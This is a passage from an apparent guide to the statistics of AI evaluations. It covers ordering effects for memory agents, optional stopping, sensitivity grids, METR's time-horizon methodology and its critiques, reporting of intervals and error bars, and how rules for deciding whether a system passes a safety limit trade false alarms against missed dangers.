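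The two studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Li and colleagues grouped tasks within one benchmark and scored the helper while it was still learning, so a grouped order gave it a narrow set of early examples. Qiu and colleagues grouped whole environments and scored the agents afterwards. Their grouped stream also ran roughly from easy to hard within each category, so it differed from the random stream in both grouping and order of difficulty.

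In the grouped order, *LifeMem* led the best rival method by 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.6 with the DeepSeek model. Both leads are smaller than the number of points it lost in a random order. To show that *LifeMem* is better in general, an evaluator would have to compare it with its rivals in the random order too.

Some case orders matter more than others. Qiu and colleagues grouped their tasks because neighbouring tasks in real use are often similar. If a company will give an agent all its invoices one week and all its contracts the next, it wants to know how the agent performs in that order, which an average over random orders would not measure. If nobody knows what order the work will come in, the order is arbitrary and the claim should still hold when the cases are shuffled.

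Some results are hard to interpret when the cases are run in only one order. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several memory methods on six data sets, each in one fixed order, and warned that the results aren't "order-invariant estimates of memory quality". One method stores summaries of procedures that worked. On 140 ALFWorld tasks, its running accuracy peaked at 100% and finished at 51.4%, slightly below the 52.9% that the same model scored without memory. The memory may have become worse as it grew, or the later tasks may have been harder. Comparing the method with the memory-free model on the same stretch of tasks would help to show which, as would running the tasks in another order.

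If an agent's memory is frozen before a test, the order of the test questions no longer affects its score, but the order of the tasks it learned from still can. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), agents built up their memory on one set of programming tasks and then took a separate test with that memory frozen. Across five shuffles of the earlier tasks, the final accuracy of two existing memory methods varied noticeably. It varied less when a controller checked suspicious changes to the memory against a small set of earlier tasks and rejected those that made performance worse.

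### Running only part of the file

Evaluators often save money by running only the first cases in a file. If someone has sorted the file, those cases may be easier, shorter or all on one subject. In the invented evaluation, the 30 short cases come first. On those alone, A would score 90% and B 70%, a lead of 20 points instead of 10. A random sample of the same size avoids this bias and costs no more. Drawing the sample in proportion from the short and long cases also preserves the file's mix of lengths.

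Putting several cases in one prompt is another way to save money. The system then reads its earlier answers before giving later ones, so a mistake or a misunderstood instruction can carry over. Separate prompts are safer. If they cost too much, the evaluator can regroup the cases at random for each run and check a sample of them individually. For the interval, the cases in each prompt form a group, so 50 cases in ten prompts need a clustered standard error based on only ten groups.

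### Stopping when the result looks good

A partial run is more misleading if the evaluator chose when to stop based on the results. After the 30 short cases, A has won 7 of the 8 decisive ones, and McNemar's mid-p value is 0.04. An evaluator who stopped there could report a significant 20-point lead. Over all 50 cases, the lead is 10 points and the mid-p value is 0.18.

This can happen in a shuffled file too. If two systems are equally good and the evaluator tests the difference at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of declaring a winner is about 19% instead of 5%. The reported lead will also tend to be too large, because the run ended when the lead was unusually big.

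A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often the evaluator looks. One way to build it is to imagine betting against the claim that A and B are equally good. The bettor starts with 1 unit. After n decisive cases, of which A has won a, the bettor has

2ⁿ / ( (n + 1) × C(n, a) )

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to arrange a wins among n cases. If the claim is true and the cases come in random order, the bet is fair, so the bettor gains nothing on average. A fair bet that starts at 1 and can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every case and declare a difference as soon as the total reaches 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm.

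The 7-to-1 split after the short cases gives 256/(9 × 8), or 3.6, which is below 20, so the evaluator would have carried on. The final 9-to-4 split gives 8,192/(14 × 715), or 0.82, slightly less than the starting stake. With 13 decisive cases, A would need 12 wins to reach 20, whereas 11 are enough for a test in which the number of cases is fixed in advance.

The same bet can be made against any other value of A's true share of decisive cases. For a share of θ, the bettor has 1 / ( (n + 1) × C(n, a) × θᵃ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵃ ), and the interval consists of every θ for which this is below 20. For A it runs from 30% to 95%, compared with 42% to 87% for the Wilson interval. It is wider because it remains valid even if testing can stop at any time.

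An evaluator who needs only a few checks can plan them instead. With five planned checks, testing at the 1% level each time keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. Stopping because the money has run out needs no correction, as long as the cases are in random order and the results didn't influence the decision.

### How many orders to try

If the ratings come from recorded matches, reshuffling takes very little compute, and 1,000 orders is a reasonable minimum. With a standard deviation of 30 points between shuffles, the average rating has a standard error of about 3 points after 100 shuffles and 1 point after 1,000. Detecting a rare reversal takes more shuffles than estimating the average. With K = 64, B leads in 1.5% of orders, and about one time in five, 100 random shuffles would include none of those orders. As a rule of thumb, if the leader never changes in m shuffles, the true share of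 reversals could still be as high as 3/m.

The evaluator should report K, the starting ratings, the average lead and its range, and the share of orders in which each system led, alongside a Bradley–Terry estimate with an interval. It also helps to compare the rating from the original match order with those from the shuffled orders. If it falls far outside their range, something probably changed during the evaluation, such as the model, the judges or the choice of opponents.

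Systems with memory need a complete new run for each order, so an evaluator may be able to run only five random orders, plus one that resembles real use. Both systems should go through the same orders, starting each one with an empty memory. Suppose A and B had memories and A led B by 14, 6, 10, 2 and 8 points in five random orders. The average lead is 8 points and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the standard error is 4.5/√5, or 2.0. With five orders, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, which gives 8 ± 5.6 points.

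That interval covers variation between orders and between runs on these 50 cases, but not variation from the choice of cases, which was the main reason for the 14-point margin on A's original lead. Five orders are also too few to rule out reversals. If B led in 45% of all orders, A would still have a 5% chance of leading in all five.

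## Varying all the choices together

A still leads B when each wrong answer loses a third of a point. A also leads narrowly when short cases have 25% of the weight instead of 60%. An evaluator who tested these changes separately could truthfully report that A's lead held under each. But with both changes together, B leads by 7.5 points.

The grid gives A's lead in percentage points for three penalties and three weights. The original evaluation is in the top left corner.

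| Penalty per wrong answer | Short cases 60% | Short cases 50% | Short cases 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +7.5 | +1.3 |
| 1/3 | +5.3 | +1.7 | −7.5 |
| 1 | −4 | −10 | −25 |

Changing one choice at a time covers only the top row and the left column, which is five of the nine cells. The share covered falls quickly as the number of choices grows. With five choices of three options each, changing one at a time covers 11 of the 243 combinations.

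### Why the changes add up to more than their sum

The penalty of 1/3 alone reduces A's lead by 4.7 points, and the lower weight alone reduces it by 8.7. Together they would reduce it by 13.4 points if their effects added up, enough to put B ahead. They actually reduce it by 17.5. The extra 4.1 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other.

This interaction comes from the long cases. Both systems gave three wrong answers on the short cases, so a penalty there takes the same amount from each. On the long cases A gave nine wrong answers and B gave two, so the penalty hurts A more as the long cases gain weight. If p is the penalty and w is the weight on short cases,

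lead = 0.20w − (0.05 + 0.35p)(1 − w)

Multiplying this out gives the term 0.35pw, which is the interaction. Without it, the penalty would lower A's score by the same number of points at every weight.

### Plotting the grid

A line chart works well for two choices, with the weight on the horizontal axis, A's lead on the vertical axis and one line for each penalty. Parallel lines would mean that the two choices don't interact. Here the lines get steeper as the penalty rises, and they cross zero at a weight of 20% with no penalty, 45% with a penalty of 1/3 and 67% with a penalty of 1.

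Joining those crossing points gives a boundary, w = (0.05 + 0.35p)/(0.25 + 0.35p), which replaces the single reversal point. Readers who know roughly how serious errors are for them and how many of their cases are short can see which side of the boundary they are on.

A heat map suits a larger grid, provided the colour changes at zero so that reversals stand out. To show a third choice, the evaluator can draw one map for each of its options. A specification curve can show many more choices, but it sorts the results by size, which makes it harder to see which combinations cause a reversal.

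Filling some grids is impractical because each new prompt or judge needs a new run. In those cases, running a random selection of the combinations is usually more informative than changing one choice at a time, because all the choices vary across the runs, which can reveal interactions between them.

### Attributing the spread to each choice

The leads in the grid range from +10 to −25. To find how much of that spread comes from the penalty, average each row and compare the row averages with the overall average of −2.3. The penalty's share is

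3 × Σ(row average − overall average)² / Σ(cell − overall average)²

where the 3 is the number of cells in each row. The same calculation on the columns gives the share for the weights, and the interaction accounts for the rest.

| Source of spread | All three penalties | Penalties 0 and 1/3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 61% | 33% |
| Weight on short cases | 34% | 65% |
| Interaction | 4% | 2% |

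Dropping the highest penalty reverses the order of importance, even though the systems' answers stay the same. The shares depend on which options are tested, so an evaluator who reports that "the penalty matters most" should always give the range of penalties tested. A small interaction share can also be misleading. Interaction accounts for only 4% of the spread here, but it more than doubles B's lead in the middle-right cell, from 3.4 points to 7.5.

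### An interval for every cell

Each cell is an estimate from the same 50 cases and needs its own interval. The calculation is the same as for any weighted lead, except that the case-by-case differences include the cell's penalty.

| Penalty | Short cases 60% | Short cases 50% | Short cases 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 ± 14 | +7.5 ± 14 | +1.3 ± 17 |
| 1/3 | +5.3 ± 17 | +1.7 ± 18 | −7.5 ± 22 |
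| 1 | −4 ± 24 | −10 ± 26 | −25 ± 33 |

These margins assume that three of B's five wrong answers, two short and one long, came on cases that A got right. Other patterns would change the margins by up to about 4 points, but every interval would still include zero. The intervals widen towards the bottom right because a penalty makes individual cases differ more and because most of the weight falls on only 20 cases.

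A difference between two cells can be clearer than the result in either one. At the original weights, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowers A's lead by 14 points, plus or minus about 13. The evidence that penalties favour B is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence about who leads at any particular penalty.

### Why "A wins in 5 of 9" is not a probability

A leads in 5 of the 9 cells, or 56%. That share depends on which options the evaluator listed, so it is not the probability that A is better. A would lead in 5 of 15 cells if the evaluator added penalties of 2 and 3, or in 9 of 15 if the added penalties were 0.1 and 0.2.

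An average of the cells is meaningful if the weights reflect real conditions. Suppose 60% of a company's cases are short, errors are harmless in 80% of its work, and an error cancels a right answer in the other 20%. A's average lead for that company is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4, or 7.2 points. Without such information, showing the whole grid is better.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, publishes a measure of AI progress that depends on several such choices. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that this isn't how long the agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

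The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. If a task has no reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

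METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's odds of success are (h/t)^β, so they reach 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The fit chooses h and β to maximise

Σ w [ S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P) ]

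Here S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, and w is 1/√(number of tasks in its family). Each task in a family of 16 has weight 1/4, so the family counts four times as much as a family with a single task. It would count 16 times as much if every task had equal weight, and the same if every family had equal weight.

METR computes the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Drawing whole families accounts for similarity between tasks in the same family, but the interval may still be too narrow when it depends on a few long tasks, as bootstrap intervals often are in small samples.

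### Claude Opus 4.6 under other choices

In March 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry tested these choices for METR in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The post focuses on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. That horizon was close to the limit of the test, so the data constrained the model's curve less than the curves of weaker models.

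| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks METR keeps private | Down 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use another curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Down 36%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10% to 15% for recent models |
| Drop the family weights | Under 10% |
| Drop the shortest tasks | Under 10% |

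METR had also found a mistake in its own fitting procedure, which until 3 March 2026 included a regularisation term, a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, more than dropping the family weights would. Because the old result came from an error, it doesn't belong among the defensible alternatives.

The choice of curve matters because the logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task a probability close to zero, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at long task lengths, so the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry illustrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

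Across the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon twofold. Several of the curves allowed for more failures on easy tasks, and some averaged nearby results without assuming a particular shape. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI did best, whereas the headline method gives each AI its own slope. Using the shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over 8 hours.

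### Choices that overlap

METR also changed some of these choices together. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, in hours. The unadjusted figures for a shared slope are approximate because they are back-calculated from rounded percentages.

| Slope | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for length errors | Private tasks | Private tasks, adjusted for length errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each AI | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
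| Shared by all AIs | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The shared slope alone lowers the headline horizon of 12.0 hours by 30%, the adjustment alone by 36%, and the private tasks alone by 40%. If these effects were independent, all three together would lower it to about 3.2 hours (12.0 × 0.70 × 0.64 × 0.60), but the actual figure is 5.6 hours. The combined effect is smaller here than the separate effects suggest, whereas in the invented evaluation it was larger.

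Sharing the slope and adjusting for errors in the task lengths overlap the most in their effects. On all tasks, sharing the slope cuts the horizon by 3.6 hours before that adjustment and raises it slightly afterwards. This is probably because length errors flatten an AI's individual curve, and both the adjustment and the shared slope counteract the flattening. An evaluator who treated them as two separate reasons to lower the estimate would count much of the same problem twice.

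The attribution method assigns about 63% of the spread in the logarithms of these eight figures to the set of tasks, 18% to the length adjustment, 6% to the slope and 13% to interactions. Logarithms are appropriate because the changes act as percentages. METR makes the length adjustment by adding extra errors to the recorded lengths, measuring how the horizon responds and extrapolating the trend back to a point with no errors. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

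### Tasks or analysis choices

METR concludes that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis, and that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals. The result for private tasks supports the conclusion about task choice. Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, the success rate rose from between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Apparently, a real strength in one type of task had added almost five hours to the estimate.

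The second point is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval around 12 hours covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of methods. METR says the uncertainty from task selection is often a factor of two in each direction. That would give an interval of 6 to 24 hours around the headline figure, but 2.8 to 11 hours around the 5.6 hours from changing all three choices. Most of the alternatives also lower the estimate, which suggests that 12 hours was too high, not just imprecise.

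### Too few long tasks

In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) objected that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025. Published descriptions showed that many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar work.

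Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, and it failed all of them, which pulled down the whole curve.

METR largely accepts the complaint about sample size. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that people overstate the precision of the estimates. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

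Later that month, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Adding tasks narrows the interval even if their lengths are wrong, because the bootstrap treats each length as exact.

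*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Most of Barry's alternatives lowered the estimates, but this result suggests that other reasonable corrections could raise them.

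### The trend is sturdier than the individual figures

shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve more or less guaranteed METR's best-known finding, that time horizons grow exponentially. A METR employee replied under the post that even a crude alternative curve gave an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to a suite spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of task length and to scores that had risen at a roughly steady rate. This answers the objection about the curve, but it confirms that the exponential growth depends on measuring difficulty by human time.

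Many errors that matter for one model's horizon leave the doubling time unchanged. Suppose each recorded task length is c × (true length)^γ. The true doubling time is then γ times the measured one, and c has no effect on it because it changes every horizon by the same factor. If METR recorded one-minute tasks correctly but ten-hour tasks at half their true length, γ would be about 0.89, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of about 117 days.

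ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A bias that grows with task length might change them more. For instance, if METR gave harder tasks to faster people, γ would be below 1, and this couldn't be detected from the available data.

Changing the tasks had a larger effect. With *Time Horizon 1.1*, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which means the revised suite measures a slightly different quantity.

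At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the evaluation, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes, show how hard it can be to tell how much each of two causes contributed to a change.

| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. Changing the tasks first raises it by 23%, and the software then adds 3%. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale assigns −8% to the software and +37% to the tasks, which combine to give the total increase of 27%. With intervals of roughly a factor of two around each figure, the apparent interaction could easily be chance. METR found that o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria on the old tasks, but the difference largely disappeared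 on the new ones.

### Curve shapes and forecasts

A stable doubling time in the past doesn't establish how horizons will grow in the future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data and found that they fit about equally well. With exponential growth, horizons reach one month in September 2028 on average and 125 years in July 2032. With one faster-than-exponential curve, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. Kwa replied that METR's results back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves, but when Moss added those results, the fits were still hard to tell apart.

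Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave less than one minute. A similar model by Barry gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. Barry suggested that Moss's model mixed rough estimates of task length with measured times, so that errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this was plausible and withdrew a claim about what METR's method computes. Because reasonable models give such different results, an 80% horizon deserves considerably less confidence than a 50% horizon.

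Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

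They compared their two new models with METR's shared-slope version on four measures of predictive accuracy, each under three ways of weighting the tasks, and put an interval on each of the 12 results. The weightings treated all tasks equally, treated all families equally, or used METR's square root. Both new models had better average scores in all 12 combinations. These results amount to fewer than 12 independent confirmations, because they share the same data and the accuracy measures are closely related, but they show the improvement doesn't depend on one favourable combination.

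Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincided, so this correction would do little to resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

### The November 2026 suite

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about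 a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

The longer tasks address the old suite's ceiling, but they make the estimated human times more important. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty might not keep rising at the same rate beyond the range of the old tasks. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with only a modest gain in ability.

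The result also depends on the kinds of task included. In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week horizon therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and a suite that gave more weight to tasks requiring judgement would probably produce a much shorter horizon for the same models.

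## Reporting the result and using it in a decision

The invented evaluation produced dozens of figures from 50 cases, and most readers will look at only a few. A good report puts those few in a short summary and gives sceptical readers enough detail to recompute the rest.

### What to include

An adequate report contains

- the claim, with the exact model versions, the kind of case and the quantity compared
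- the number of cases, the number of runs per case and any groups of related cases
- each score with its interval, the confidence level and the method
- the difference between the systems with its own interval, paired if possible
- every specification the evaluators tried, marking those they chose before seeing the results
- the reversal points
- a file of case-level results

NIST also recommends stating whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and which assumptions it depends on. If a language model graded the responses, Yorke recommends rerunning each judging setup unchanged and reporting both how many individual verdicts change and how much the score changes.

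The case-level file should list every run separately. Two agents can both score 70% even if one fails the same 30% of tasks every time and the other fails different tasks on each run. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that developers can target the first agent's failures but not the second's.

Evaluators can share case-level results without revealing the questions. A file of 50 rows, each with a case number, the case length and the two outcomes, is enough to recalculate every interval, weighting and penalty for A and B. Testing another parser would require the responses, which might reveal the questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, warns that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. It suggests sharing different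 amounts of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer.

A summary of the invented evaluation could read:

Systems A and B each attempted the same 50 cases once (30 short, 20 long). A answered 38 correctly (76%, 95% Wilson interval 63% to 86%) and B answered 33 correctly (66%, 52% to 78%). A's lead is 10 percentage points, with a 95% paired interval of −5 to +24 (Bonett–Price), so we cannot tell from these data which system is better. A leads in accuracy unless short cases get 20% of the weight or less. A gave 12 wrong answers and B gave 5, so B moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.71 of a point, or 0.43 if short and long cases count equally. All of these thresholds could change with new cases. The evaluation did not test other prompts, repeated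 runs or whether either system had seen the cases in training.

### How readers misread error bars

An error bar may show one standard error on either side of a score or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that readers treat the shorter bar as nearly certain to contain the true value, although it does so only about 68% of the time. For A and B, the standard-error bars run from 70% to 82% and from 59% to 73%. They overlap by less than 3 points, which makes A look almost clearly ahead, whereas the 95% intervals overlap by 15 points.

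When the standard-error bars of two independent scores are the same length and just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. When 95% confidence-interval bars of equal length just touch, it is about 0.006. A reader who uses touching bars as the cut-off will therefore see too many differences with standard-error bars and too few with 95% bars.

The Canadian guidance makes the second mistake. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, and the guidance suggests that a model with 87 correct answers may be no better because the intervals overlap. That conclusion is right for these scores, because McNemar's mid-p value would be 0.06 even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus 4 more questions. But the same reasoning could fail for a model with 90 correct answers. Its interval would still overlap the first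 model's by more than 6 points, yet the mid-p value would be 0.04 if it got 9 questions right that the first model got wrong and got 2 wrong that the first model got right.

Changing the chart can help readers interpret intervals. Arawjo summarises a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher, *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, which describes two problems with error bars on bar charts. People judge values inside the coloured bar to be more likely than values outside it, and they treat values beyond the end of an error bar as ruled out. In the experiments, readers drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour fades beyond the 95% interval. Violin plots, whose width shows how plausible each value is, did equally well.

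Arawjo proposes a version for small evaluations that is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For A, those intervals run from 63% to 86%, 58% to 88% and 53% to 90%. The 2014 experiments tested the original design, so they are only indirect evidence for this version. Separate plots for A and B also can't show that the two systems attempted the same cases. The clearest chart for a claim about which system is better plots the difference between them, with a line at zero.

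### "No significant difference" and hidden bias

With 50 cases, an evaluator would miss a true 10-point lead about 71% of the time, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equal. This matters for safety when a developer reports that a new version is "not significantly worse" than the old one, since a small enough test will almost always produce that result.

To show that two systems are practically equal, the evaluator decides how big a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole interval for the difference stays within that limit in either direction. For A and B, getting an interval within −5 to +5 points would take about 400 cases, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

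An interval does not cover everything that might be wrong with a score, though some readers assume it does. Suppose a model has memorised 100 questions from a 500-question benchmark and would answer 70% of new questions correctly. Its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%, or 76%, with an interval of about 72% to 80%, which excludes the true 70%. ISED suggests keeping some questions private and comparing the scores on the private and public parts. A score several points lower on the private part would be a warning sign, provided the two parts are equally hard.

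### What official guidance asks for

NIST's main guidance on benchmark evaluations still appears to be a draft. NIST announced the first public version, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Its list of evaluation news shows no final version. The newest item on the list, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments until February 2027 on a separate draft about uplift, the extent to which an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

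According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the AI 800-2 draft recommends reporting either confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within the benchmark's scope. A comment on the draft from Princeton researchers quotes its warning that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or test conditions. The draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions. The researchers want it to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. They are partly promoting their own reliability measures, but an average score does count a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as equal failures.

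The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using average scores to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the settings they tried and discarded. Its document doesn't cover how to interpret results.

The network recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of cases and report results on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. This is hard to do in a small evaluation. With 50 cases, it leaves 10 to 15 for the final result, and a score of 11 out of 15 has an interval from 48% to 89%. The network says the 20% to 30% share is only a rule of thumb. An evaluator with 50 cases would do better to write a few extra ones for adjusting the prompts and keep all 50 for the result.

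The Canadian guidance says almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. It asks evaluators to explain why they chose their metrics, but it doesn't ask them to report what other reasonable metrics would have shown.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to base decisions to develop or release a model on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must therefore decide in advance which capability levels would be unacceptable. An appendix to the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion) and external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test).

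The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that signatories may need to use at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A score from 50 cases that falls just below a limit could hardly do that, because its interval would extend well above the limit.

### What developers and evaluators publish

Arawjo's post also looks at error bars in published results. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system, while Scale AI's leaderboard described its margins only as a "range". Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in just two views of its data. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, METR's on time horizons, and those bars were faint and easy to miss.

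Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but didn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or intervals. Taken literally, the label means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed, so the bars would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. In Miller's example of ten runs on 30 cases, leaving out that uncertainty more than halves the margin.

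Results from late 2026 have similar gaps. Anthropic's November results on the Remote Labor Index did not include the project-by-project outcomes needed for a paired comparison. These gaps are partly due to evaluation software. Arawjo found in September that two widely used tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, offered no measure of uncertainty. Google's LLM Comparator showed 95% intervals but not how they were calculated.

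### Passing or failing a safety limit

Suppose an organisation will deploy a system only if it gives wrong answers on fewer than 25% of cases, because those answers could hurt someone. Abstaining is safe and doesn't count as an error. The organisation might compare this limit with the point estimate of the error rate, the error rate under the least favourable defensible marking, or the upper end of an interval. The least favourable marking here is the strict one, which counts four of A's right answers and one of B's as errors. The interval is a one-sided 95% Wilson interval, which uses a multiplier of 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only underestimating the error rate is dangerous.

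| Figure compared with the 25% limit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 24%, passes | 10%, passes |
| Strict marking | 32%, fails | 12%, passes |
| Upper bound | 35%, fails | 19%, passes |
| Upper bound with strict marking | 44%, fails | 22%, passes |

B passes on every row, so nobody needs to argue about the rule. A passes only on its point estimate.

Each rule strikes a different balance between false alarms, which block a safe system, and missed dangers, which let an unsafe one through. The next table shows how often each happens with 50 cases. It assumes that the standard marking is correct and that strict marking always adds four errors, as it did for A.

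| Rule | Most errors allowed | Blocks a system with a true error rate of 15% | Approves a system with a true error rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 12 | 3% | 22% |
| Strict marking | 8 | 33% | 2% |
| Upper bound | 7 | 48% | 0.7% |
| Upper bound with strict marking | 3 | 95% | almost 0% |

Using the point estimate lets through more than one in five of the unsafe systems. The last rule stops nearly all of them but also blocks almost every system with a true error rate of 15%, so an organisation that adopted it would gain little from running the test.

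With 200 cases, using the upper bound would block the 15% system about 3% of the time instead of 48%, and would approve the 30% system less than 0.1% of the time. Strict marking would benefit much less from the extra cases. If it still added errors on 8% of cases, it would block the 15% system about 24% of the time. More data doesn't resolve a disagreement about marking, so the graders would have to agree on what counts as an error.

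If the strict marking is correct, a system with a 20% error rate under the standard marking has a true error rate of 28%, which is above the limit. The point-estimate rule, which ignores the strict marking, would wrongly approve this system 81% of the time, compared with 31% for the strict-marking rule.

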